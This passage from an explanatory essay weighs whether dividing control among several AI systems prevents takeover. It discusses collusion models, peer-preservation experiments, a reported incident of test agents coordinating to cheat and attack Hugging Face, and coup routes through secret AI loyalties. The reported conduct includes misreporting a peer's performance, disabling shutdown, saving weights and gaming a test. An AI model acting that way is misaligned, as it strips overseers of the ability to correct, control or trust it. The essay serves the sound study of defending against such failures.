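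An auditor without access to the developers' records can still compare outputs. The Google and Writer models that gave the same wrong answers 99.9% of the time would have stood out immediately. Tieman and Markou's compression test can reveal less obvious similarities. Their plain comparison rated Granite and Hermes almost exactly as similar to each other as GPT-5.6 and Grok. After they corrected for how often each character appears, Granite and Hermes were closer than expected, and GPT-5.6 and Grok were further apart than expected. An auditor can use such results to choose which pairs to investigate, though they do not prove a common origin.

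An auditor with access to the weights can look for traits that a model picked up from another model's outputs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the changes in a student model's weights, without seeing its training data. Records are still essential, because Hu and colleagues' corrupted models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

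The auditor should also run both systems through the same scenarios and count how often they misbehave together. Interviews are a poor substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the target of its attack was a real person. Given all sixteen, it said when asked that an attack would harm someone, but then resumed the task and continued attacking in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This is mildly encouraging for the design in which one system acts and others check it, since a model that only judges a proposal may recognise harm that it would disregard while pursuing the task itself.

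The findings can go into the list of groups that might fail together, which Malkhi and Reiter ask designers to draw up. Suppose that systems A and B have the same base model, that one AI model graded the training answers of both C and D, and that E has no such links. If each group has a 10% chance of being compromised and its members always fail together, a quorum of three out of five fails whenever two of the three groups are compromised. The risk is 2.8%, compared with 0.86% for five independent systems. If the same model had also graded E's answers, C, D and E could reach the quorum by themselves, and the risk would be 10%, the same as for a single system.

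## Would separate AI systems cooperate against people?

Shared training can make several systems turn against people at the same time. Even systems that became misaligned for unrelated reasons and want different things can cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve, if each expects to gain by helping the others. Researchers call this collusion. If compromised systems with different aims cannot work together, the earlier figures for a quorum of three are too pessimistic.

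### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for systems far more capable than people. His argument rests on six conditions. It first appeared in the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates it.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
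|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | A single refusal defeats it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims |
| Any system can contact any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see what the others did | They decide once and see little |
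| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their circumstances |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the right-hand column. An organisation that wants good plans will ask several different models to propose them and others to find the faults. A model whose job is to expose bad plans has a reason to expose deceptive ones, and one such auditor may be enough to break up a conspiracy. Designers can also give each system only the information it needs and clear its memory before each new problem.

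Memory lets AI systems reward one another for keeping quiet about collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents that interact repeatedly, meaning none of them gains by breaking it off. Suppose colluding earns a system 5 points a round and loyal work earns 4. Exposing the others earns 10 points once, but they never collude with it again, so it earns 4 points in each later round. If the chance of a further round is always δ, colluding earns an expected total of 5/(1 − δ), and exposing the others earns 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Colluding earns more only if δ is above 5/6. If there is just one round, exposing the others earns 10 points and colluding earns 5.

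Drexler was thinking mainly of systems that answer questions, and systems running a power grid meet fewer of the conditions. There are only five of them, and with a quorum of three, a harmful action can go ahead even if two refuse. The systems also act all day and see the results of one another's actions. Even if the operator cut every data link between them, they could in principle signal through the grid itself, because a system that can change a power station's output can alter the grid's frequency, which all the others measure. The design in which one system acts and others check it comes closer to what Drexler describes, because a checker can judge each proposal without remembering earlier ones.

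Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But an operator has to know whether a particular arrangement works, which is a harder question.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered Drexler in 2022. He imagined twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He considers it arrogant to think that people could set up a contest those systems would not find a way out of. The systems might not even need to talk, because each could simulate a range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People would be left out because they cannot predict the systems well enough to take part.

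Drexler objected that ruling out a whole class of designs requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a proof, and agreed that in some possible sets of twenty such systems one would betray the rest. He also found it quite plausible that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to protect themselves from stronger systems six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to design and test defences, and build those defences before the stronger systems arrived. By this point, their main disagreement was over whether weak systems would be useful enough, rather than whether they would collude.

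Yudkowsky also worried that AI systems set to catch one another's deception would have to be good at thinking about deception, and about other minds generally. He would rather build a system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. A grid operator can't easily follow that advice, because a checker without any information about how takeovers work would probably miss one.

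### Are systems with different aims rivals?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the systems all gain from cooperating. One critic denied this in the discussion that followed, arguing that two systems with unrelated long-term aims would both want control of the same resources, so whatever one gained the other would lose. Two players in such a contest, called a constant-sum contest, have nothing to gain from working together.

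Suppose systems A and B each want control of a country, and people will shut both down if neither gets it.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two AI systems, A and B, can both gain by cooperating against people. Suppose control is worth 1 to each system, and losing to the other or being shut down is worth 0. If they remove the people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. This incentive would disappear if the contest were constant-sum, with the other's victory as bad for each system as its own would be good. The payoffs would then be 1 and −1, so a coin toss would be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could build two systems with exactly opposite aims, because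 current training gives them too little control over a model's goals. Drexler's scheme, however, only needs the systems to have opposing interests in whether one exposes the other, which it creates by rewarding exposure.

The critic replied that somebody will win in the long run, so the last row of the table hardly matters. On this view, people are a third player, and A might as easily side with people against B as with B against people. Any alliance would last only until one partner could overpower the other. The last row matters a great deal to an operator who can still switch both systems off, but the critic's point about betrayal is a good one. If A thinks it has only a 10% chance of beating B once the people are gone, the alliance is worth 0.1 to A, which is better than being shut down but worse than a loyal role under human control that A values at 0.2. What people offer loyal systems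 may therefore matter as much as how far the systems' aims differ.

Rivalry also weakens if the systems can divide what they win. Suppose A values all the country's resources at 1, none at 0, and half at 0.8, because the second half adds little to what it can do with the first. If B has the same preferences, a peaceful split is worth 0.8 to each, compared with 0.5 for a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing.

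### Why misaligned systems might prefer each other as partners

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), tries to explain why separate AI systems would ally with one another rather than with people. It begins with two familiar arguments. The first is that, although there are many ways to reason badly, systems that reason very well should converge on similar methods, so each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. The second is that very capable systems could work out how to state their own aims exactly and check one another's. They could then build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their aims and give it control, so that none would risk betrayal afterwards. People could not join such an agreement, because in this scenario they have not learned how to specify their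 own values or verify those of an AI.

The essay treats both arguments as plausible but unnecessary, and relies mainly on the speed of negotiation. In its central story, two colonial powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe whose land they want. The tribe tries to play them off against each other. But the powers meet constantly and understand each other quickly, while talks with the tribe are rare and slow. By the time one power has considered the tribe's offer, its rival has heard about it and made that power a better one. AI systems could likewise reach a deal with one another before people had finished drafting an offer.

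One reply to the essay disputes its account of history, pointing out that colonial powers repeatedly fought one another, often with local allies, and that some native peoples did much better than others. The critic also thinks that misaligned systems would face a coalition of systems whose training had partly succeeded. Members of that coalition would share at least some concern for people, while the misaligned systems would cooperate only for convenience. On a grid where each of five systems independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the uncompromised systems would nearly always outnumber the compromised ones.

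Another reply is that an AI system would have no opportunity to bargain if it handled each request and then discarded every trace of it, as many online services do. This design suits a system that checks other systems' work, but not one that manages a region for months.

The argument from speed is the easiest of the three for a designer to address, because it depends on how freely the systems can communicate, while the other two depend on how capable the systems are.

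### A model of when joining pays

The systems Yudkowsky describes cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. In a simple model, five systems each decide whether to join a takeover attempt without seeing the others' choices. The attempt succeeds if at least three join. A system that joins gets 10 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while one that stays loyal gets 4 either way. A system does better on average by joining only if the chance of success is above 40%.

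A system that joins needs at least two of the other four to join as well. If each of them does so independently with probability *q*, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³

The subtracted terms are the chance that none of the four joins and the chance that exactly one does. The result passes 40% when *q* is about 0.33, so a system will join only if it estimates that each of the others has at least roughly a one-in-three chance of joining. The attempt's chance of success is 5% if each of the others has a 10% chance of joining, and 69% if each has a 50% chance.

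The same five systems can therefore all stay loyal or all join a takeover, depending on what each expects the others to do. Human coup plotters also have to guess whether the others will join.

The model can also be used to compare Drexler's first two conditions. With 21 systems, of which eleven must join, the required belief rises only from 33% to 45%. As long as a bare majority is enough, it never passes 50%, however many systems there are. But if all five systems must join, it rises to 80%. The share of systems that must take part matters most, though requiring unanimity also makes needed actions easy to block.

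### Rewards for reporting

Rewards for reporting discourage collusion in two ways. First, they offer a better alternative to joining. If exposing the attempt is worth 6 to a system, compared with 4 for staying loyal, joining is worthwhile only when success is more than 60% likely. Second, a report can stop the attempt, so every system that declines to join becomes a danger to those that do. The table shows the minimum probability a system must assign to each of the others joining before it will join too, assuming that a single report always defeats the attempt.

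| Best alternative to joining | If systems that decline stay silent | If systems that decline all report |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, worth 4 | 33% | 80% |
| Reporting, worth 6 | 44% | 88% |
| Reporting, worth 8 | 58% | 95% |

Doubling the value of the alternative raises the threshold from 33% to 58%, but dependable reporting raises it to 80% even without extra payment. This supports Drexler's emphasis on auditors, provided they learn of the attempt in time and somebody acts on their reports.

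Operators would have to reward AI systems for providing evidence against other systems, not just for accusing them. Otherwise, a compromised system could earn the reward by falsely accusing trustworthy ones, and perhaps get them replaced.

A reward also has to be large compared with what the systems could gain from a takeover. If a successful takeover were worth 100 instead of 10, joining would be worthwhile with a 4% chance of success. Each system would then need to believe there was only a 9% chance of the others joining, or 45% if every system that declined made a report. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, because a misaligned system with ambitions for the whole future might value success thousands of times more than anything an operator could offer.

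### When one system's choice is evidence about the others

Near-copies can't reasonably treat each other's choices as unrelated to their own, as the systems considered so far have done. If a system finds itself inclined to join a takeover attempt, other systems with almost the same training and information probably are too. Its choice is evidence of what they will do, even though it doesn't cause their choices.

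Suppose there is a chance *c* that the other four systems will decide exactly as this one does, and that otherwise each joins with a probability of 10%. If this system joins, the chance of success is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 5.2%, which exceeds 40% when *c* is above 37%. So a system that thinks unrelated systems would hardly ever join might still join if it were moderately confident that the others were copies of itself.

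Rewards for reporting are much less effective against near-copies. If all five systems are certain to choose alike, each gets 10 by joining, so no reward below 10 changes the decision. Three near-copies are enough to meet the quorum, unless one of the other two systems finds out and reports.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its near-copies will choose, or consider only what the choice causes. An operator can mostly ignore the dispute, because near-copies will tend to act alike whichever way they reason.

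### Do models protect one another?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) gives some evidence on how current models treat each other. It covers eight models from six developers: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), V3.1 (DeepSeek), Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) and GLM 4.7 (Z.ai). Each model worked for a fictional company on a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, its "peer". In some scenarios the task was to mark the peer's work, which was poor, and in others it was to manage files on a server that held the peer's weights. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. The only information it had about the peer was that the peer existed and how their past work together had gone.

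Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models tested protected a peer model in some trials, by misreporting its performance, interfering with its shutdown or saving its weights. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended instead to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. The models did more to protect peers that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some that had not.

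Having a peer also made most of the models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present and in 1% when it was alone.

Critics of earlier experiments on self-preservation objected that the instructions had pushed models into it. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which such behaviour almost disappeared once the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, says her team's instructions contained no such language.

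Solidarity among AI systems is only one possible explanation for this behaviour. The models may instead have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity, and Song says they do not know the cause.

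A later replication makes solidarity look less likely. Five of the models again protected a peer more when it had a better record of cooperation, though some rates differed considerably from the original results, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low mark. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

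Which explanation is right matters for a grid divided among AI systems. A checker that is reluctant to harm others may pass a compromised system's work to keep that system running, which makes it a poor checker. But that reluctance gives it no reason to help the system attack people, and might well give it a reason to refuse.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on whether models treat peers differently depending on who developed them. It tested five models in seven settings for apparent concern for another model's welfare, such as support for an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. Buying from different developers may therefore weaken this favouritism, at least for those two models. But supporting a distressed agent is very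 different from joining a takeover, and a model that does the first might not do the second.

### Cooperation among current agents

A real incident in July 2026 shows more about collusion than these scenarios do. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of agents, each in its own environment and supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and helped one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

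The large number of agents did not prevent collusion, because collusion did not require all of them to take part. Those that stayed out could have stopped it by telling someone, but apparently none tried. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, records show three agents considering whether to warn people, but the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any did. In the threshold model, this corresponds to the table column where systems that decline stay silent, which is where joining is easiest. The agents may not have stayed silent out of loyalty to the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams can also neglect to raise problems when they are not colluding.

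The incident is weaker evidence about systems from different developers. One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, for roughly 5%. The agents were near-copies doing similar tasks, so each could benefit directly from what the others discovered. Their job was to pass the test, and none had been assigned to monitor the others. They were trying to cheat on the test rather than take power, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

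### Which premises depend on stronger systems

There is good evidence that near-copies of present models can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and can open communication channels the developer did not intend. A design that relies on limiting communication therefore has to work even when some of the limits fail. There is also fair evidence that a model asked to judge another may be too lenient, whether or not the same developer built both.

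The evidence does not show that current models with conflicting aims would make a deal to seize power. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) asked several models about AI strategy and found that they generally rejected deals with rogue AI systems, though some endorsed sabotage to prevent what they saw as threats from AI. The test was small and exploratory, and cost less than $20 to run. Answers to hypothetical questions are also weak evidence of how models will act. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 acknowledged that an attack would cause harm and then continued it.

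Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems being able to predict one another well without talking. Current models have shown mixed signs of this ability at best. The small models that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to agree on a number even after long discussion. More capable agents organised themselves quickly in the July incident, but only by exchanging messages, which people can look for and sometimes read.

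The treaty described in *A Common-Sense Case* requires even more, because a system would have to state its own aims precisely and prove to a suspicious partner that the statement was true. Human researchers can't yet do this for any leading model. If AI systems learned to do it, they could trust one another far more than a reward for reporting would allow. But people could use the same method to find out which of the five systems were compromised, if they learned of it first.

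## Does dividing control stop a person from seizing it through AI?

Five AI systems that all obey one commander are no safer than one. How much dividing control helps against a human-led takeover therefore depends on who is trying to seize power and how that person came to control the systems.

### How AI could replace a coup's accomplices

Forethought notes that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Its April 2025 report on coups describes three ways AI better than top human experts could remove that obstacle.

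The most direct way for a person to seize control through AI is to replace people with AI that openly obeys one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders without anyone having to hide anything.

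The danger of secret loyalties comes more from developers. An executive whose company uses AI to build AI could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor. By the time an army tests a model, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the model might be better at hiding it than the army's auditors are at finding it. Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily do this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because it would take a lot of human technical work. If AI did that work instead, there would be no colleagues involved who could notice.

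The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking or weapons design. They could then break into the state's military systems or secretly build their own force, even if the army used no AI.

### Which danger each proposal addresses

Forethought matches its proposed rules to the routes they are meant to block. The last column of the table below lists Forethought's caveats and some other gaps.

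| Route to power | Proposal | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | No one person commands enough systems for a coup | The leader chooses the other commanders |
| A developer plants a secret loyalty | Several independent AI projects build military systems | One project's AI helps to build all of them |
| Someone hacks military AI | Defenders use powerful AI to secure critical systems first | Different systems share a flaw |
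| Someone secretly builds a private force | Government bodies oversee AI weapons development | The builder hides the work from them |

Using several projects is the proposal closest to the divided power grid. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's armed drones, and an insider at one company has planted a secret loyalty in its drones. The insider controls a third of the drones, which might be enough to seize power. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The remaining drones protect against a coup only if they have orders to resist.

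Secret loyalties at two companies can be combined only if they serve the same person. That is unlikely if the culprits are executives at rival firms, and more likely if one foreign intelligence service has infiltrated both. A single AI project could also compromise all three companies' drones if they all used its models to write their software. Forethought therefore recommends having several AI projects as well as several manufacturers.

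None of this restrains a leader who can lawfully command every supplier's systems. Forethought suggests two ways to divide command in that case. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general would still have to go through them to command a large force. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several officials approved the order, and perhaps a court could veto it.

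Suppose a leader tries to seize 10,000 drones with an unlawful order, and each person who receives it independently has a 10% chance of obeying. If one commander controls all the drones, the leader has a 10% chance of getting them all. If 200 officers control 50 drones each, the leader can expect to get about 1,000 and has almost no chance of getting even 2,000. If three of five officials must approve the order, the chance of getting all the drones is 0.86%.

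Those figures assume that officers decide independently. A declared emergency, or a legal opinion that the order is valid, could persuade most of them at once. Requiring several people to approve an order is also a much weaker safeguard if the leader can replace those who refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. If each new appointee has a 50% chance of agreeing, a leader who starts with no support needs an average of six appointments to get three approvals.

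Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

### What happens when rulers split their armed forces

Governments have long tried something similar with people, called counterbalancing. A ruler keeps a presidential guard, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command, so that no single force can easily seize power. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) used data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, uses data on security forces in 100 countries, according to the New Books Network.

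However, counterbalancing doesn't seem to deter coup attempts. The 2018 study did not find that it was associated with fewer attempts, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says the practice can even provoke attempts by making the army resentful.

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. If counterbalancing cut the success rate from 50% to 30%, for example, attempts would have to become about two thirds more frequent to cancel the benefit.

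The most serious drawback, which that comparison leaves out, is that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when a second armed force is there to resist it. De Bruin compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

These results come from rulers who chose to divide their forces, so the circumstances in which they did so may explain part of the difference. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to fragment their forces when the army might retaliate, and emphasises timing. If rulers mostly wait until the army is weak, later coups might fail partly because of that weakness. But rulers who already expect a coup have more reason to create a second force, which could make counterbalancing look worse at deterring attempts than it is.

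De Bruin's explanation of why counterbalancing works matters more for AI than the size of the effect. She concludes that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for forces to coordinate. A presidential guard, for instance, may expect the army to disband it after a coup. Buying AI from separate companies and limiting communication between the systems makes coordination harder, but it gives none of the systems a reason to resist. That reason has to come from training, such as a firm rule against following illegal orders, or from commanders who would be worse off after a coup.

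Counterbalancing also protects rulers from their armies, which is different from protecting a country from its ruler. A president who commands both the army and the guard has little to fear from either. De Bruin says counterbalancing can create incentives to repress civilians, so a second AI-run force under the same president could make it easier to abuse power.

### Coups as a guess about who will win

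Reviewer Jerg Gutmann praised De Bruin's data but wanted her book to make more use of game theory. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) takes that approach, treating a coup as a coordination game in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers may have political preferences, but they badly want to avoid a war within the army, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they already control the country.

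A small model shows how this could sway even loyal troops. Suppose a brigade values an outcome at 3 if it and the rest of the army both back the government, and at 1 if both back the plotters. If they back opposite sides, they fight, which is worth −5. If *p* is the chance that the rest of the army backs the plotters, then backing the government is worth 3 − 8*p* on average and backing the plotters is worth 6*p* − 5. The brigade does better by joining the plotters once *p* is above 57%, even though it would rather the government survived. Its own preference matters less the more it fears a civil war, so if fighting is worth −20 instead, the threshold falls to 52%.

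This fits De Bruin's finding reasonably well. If everyone knows that a presidential guard has strong reasons to resist, the plotters' victory looks less certain, and other units are less likely to join the coup.

An AI-run force with a fixed duty to defend the constitution wouldn't change sides just because coup plotters seemed to be winning, and officers who knew this would be less inclined to join the plot. But such a force might also keep fighting when human troops would have given up to avoid bloodshed, which could make civil war more likely.

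AI could also change what human officers believe. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of a military relies on one AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone who relies on it, all at once, that the coup has broad support and has effectively already succeeded. This would work like capturing a radio station, except that officers would hear the message from an adviser they trust. Using several systems helps here. If officers are spread evenly over five systems and the plotters control one, only a fifth of them get the false report, and they can compare it with what their colleagues have heard. In Forethought's scenario, several companies supply advisory systems, but most officers use the best one.

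### How the Pentagon divides its purchases

The US military now buys AI from several companies, but mainly for reasons unrelated to coups. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote that Anthropic's models were the first on classified networks. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

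The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has since made agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It says it wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who called relying on a single model a mistake. He was concerned that the model might fall behind its competitors.

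This kind of purchasing gives the Pentagon alternatives, but it doesn't require one company's model to check or approve what another's proposes. Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, and that each model suited different missions. The eight suppliers also don't provide eight independent models, since some of them, such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, run other developers' models in their data centres. All eight sell to a department under one secretary and one president.

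Having several suppliers may even make it easier for a leader to get around a refusal. Forethought puts some hope in contracts because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon did fail to make Anthropic change its terms, but it could switch to other suppliers. By September, according to Michael, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, but Toh and Mullins write that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The switch would probably have been quicker if several models had already been installed. An official who can choose among eight suppliers needs only one to agree to a request, whereas a quorum would require several.

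The suppliers could also end up with similar rules. The Pentagon insisted that software be available for "all lawful purposes", and its agreements with the eight companies refer to lawful operational use. That wording would forbid an openly illegal coup, but it would help much less in a constitutional crisis, when the president's lawyers say an order is legal and a court disagrees. Models with quite different training might all treat the order as legal if their suppliers' contracts or their own instructions required it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A low refusal rate helps analysts whose models keep declining ordinary military questions, but if every supplier provides one, the military loses a check that separate training might have provided.

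Some of the missing oversight could come from outside the department. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require new reporting about large AI contractors. These reports could let Congress notice if one office was gaining control of too many systems, but they would not stop an unlawful order.

### One authority over several developers

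A government can also act on the developers themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew these models, its two most powerful, for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

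The department probably relied on export-control rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without notice or public consultation. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time export controls had been used to restrict access to an AI model. S&P Global reported that a department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

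The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and use it for a cyberattack, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

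On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again with restricted access, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials were also putting pressure on OpenAI. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the policy that followed as a licensing system in practice.

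The episode shows that separate companies can share a single point of control. The eight companies with Pentagon agreements are all American, so officials could send a similar letter to any of them. This was not a takeover, and there is no sign that officials wanted to direct what the models did. The same kind of power could be valuable if a company executive had planted a secret loyalty in the models, since somebody would have to be able to shut them down. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

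Legal review may also come too late. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that giving people access to a model counts as releasing controlled technology, but Anthropic had already complied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, in the separate dispute over the "supply chain risk" label, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, with one judge dissenting. The ruling came seven months after the government imposed the label, while a coup could be over in a day.

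Withdrawing a model only stops it from acting, but that can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose five AI systems vote on actions for a power grid, and an official commands two of them and can order the developers of the other three to withdraw them. If an action needs a majority of the systems still running, the official can withdraw two, leaving three, and then approve anything with the two he commands. If an action always needs three approvals, his two are never enough, although he could prevent any action from being approved by withdrawing the other three. Requiring a fixed number of approvals is therefore safer against a takeover, provided that the official can't also choose the replacements.

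An operator could make withdrawal harder by keeping its own copies of the models, because an order to the developer would then not switch them off. The government could still order the operator to do so. To guard against that, some of the systems would have to be controlled by authorities that the official doesn't command, such as regional governments, or run under the laws of another country, which could then order them switched off itself.

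## Has federalism protected governments from capture?

Putting some of a country's AI systems under regional governments protects the systems from a national leader only if the leader doesn't control those governments too. A faction captures a public body when it gains control of that body and uses it for its own ends. Federal countries divide power between a national government and elected state governments, partly to make it harder for a faction to capture the whole country.

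### Madison's argument

James Madison defended this arrangement in essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US constitution. One of them, *The Federalist 10* (1787), defines a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the community's lasting good. Other citizens can outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress people by constitutional means. Madison saw only two ways to prevent this: stop a majority from having the same harmful motive at the same time, or stop those who have it from acting together.

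Madison argued in Federalist No. 10 that in a large country an oppressive majority is less likely to form and less able to act together. A large country contains more economic interests and religious groups, so one motive is less likely to unite a majority. If one does, its supporters are scattered and find it hard to discover how strong they are. People with dishonourable plans also trust one another less as the number who have to agree grows. For AI systems, the first effect corresponds to making failures less correlated and the second to making collusion harder.

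Madison expected factions to win individual states. He wrote that their leaders "may kindle a flame within their particular States" but could not spread it to the rest. This implies that winning one state would not make a faction more likely to win another. If a faction had an independent 20% chance of winning each of the thirteen original states, it would have a 95% chance of winning at least one but only a 0.7% chance of winning a majority of seven or more.

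Madison added in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that the state and national governments would control each other, while the branches of each would check one another. He called this a "double security". He thought this required the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. He made an exception for choosing judges, partly because permanent tenure would soon end their dependence on whoever had appointed them. He also wanted the two houses of the legislature to have different methods of election and different principles of action, much as engineers ask teams to write redundant programs by different methods.

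Even independent officials might not resist, so Madison wanted to give them the legal power to do so and a personal motive, by making their own ambitions depend on defending their office. De Bruin similarly concluded from research on coups that soldiers resist more readily when they have something to lose.

### Federal and unitary democracies compared

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, tested whether federal democracies are less prone to backsliding than unitary ones, where regions have no constitutionally protected share of power. Backsliding means that national leaders erode democracy from above. The study covered 1974 to 2021 and included 105 countries that had been democracies for at least eight years in a row. It counted a country as backsliding if its score on an index of liberal democracy fell significantly below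 its earlier peak and at least two other indices confirmed the decline.

| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies studied | 18 | 87 |
| Democracies that backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |

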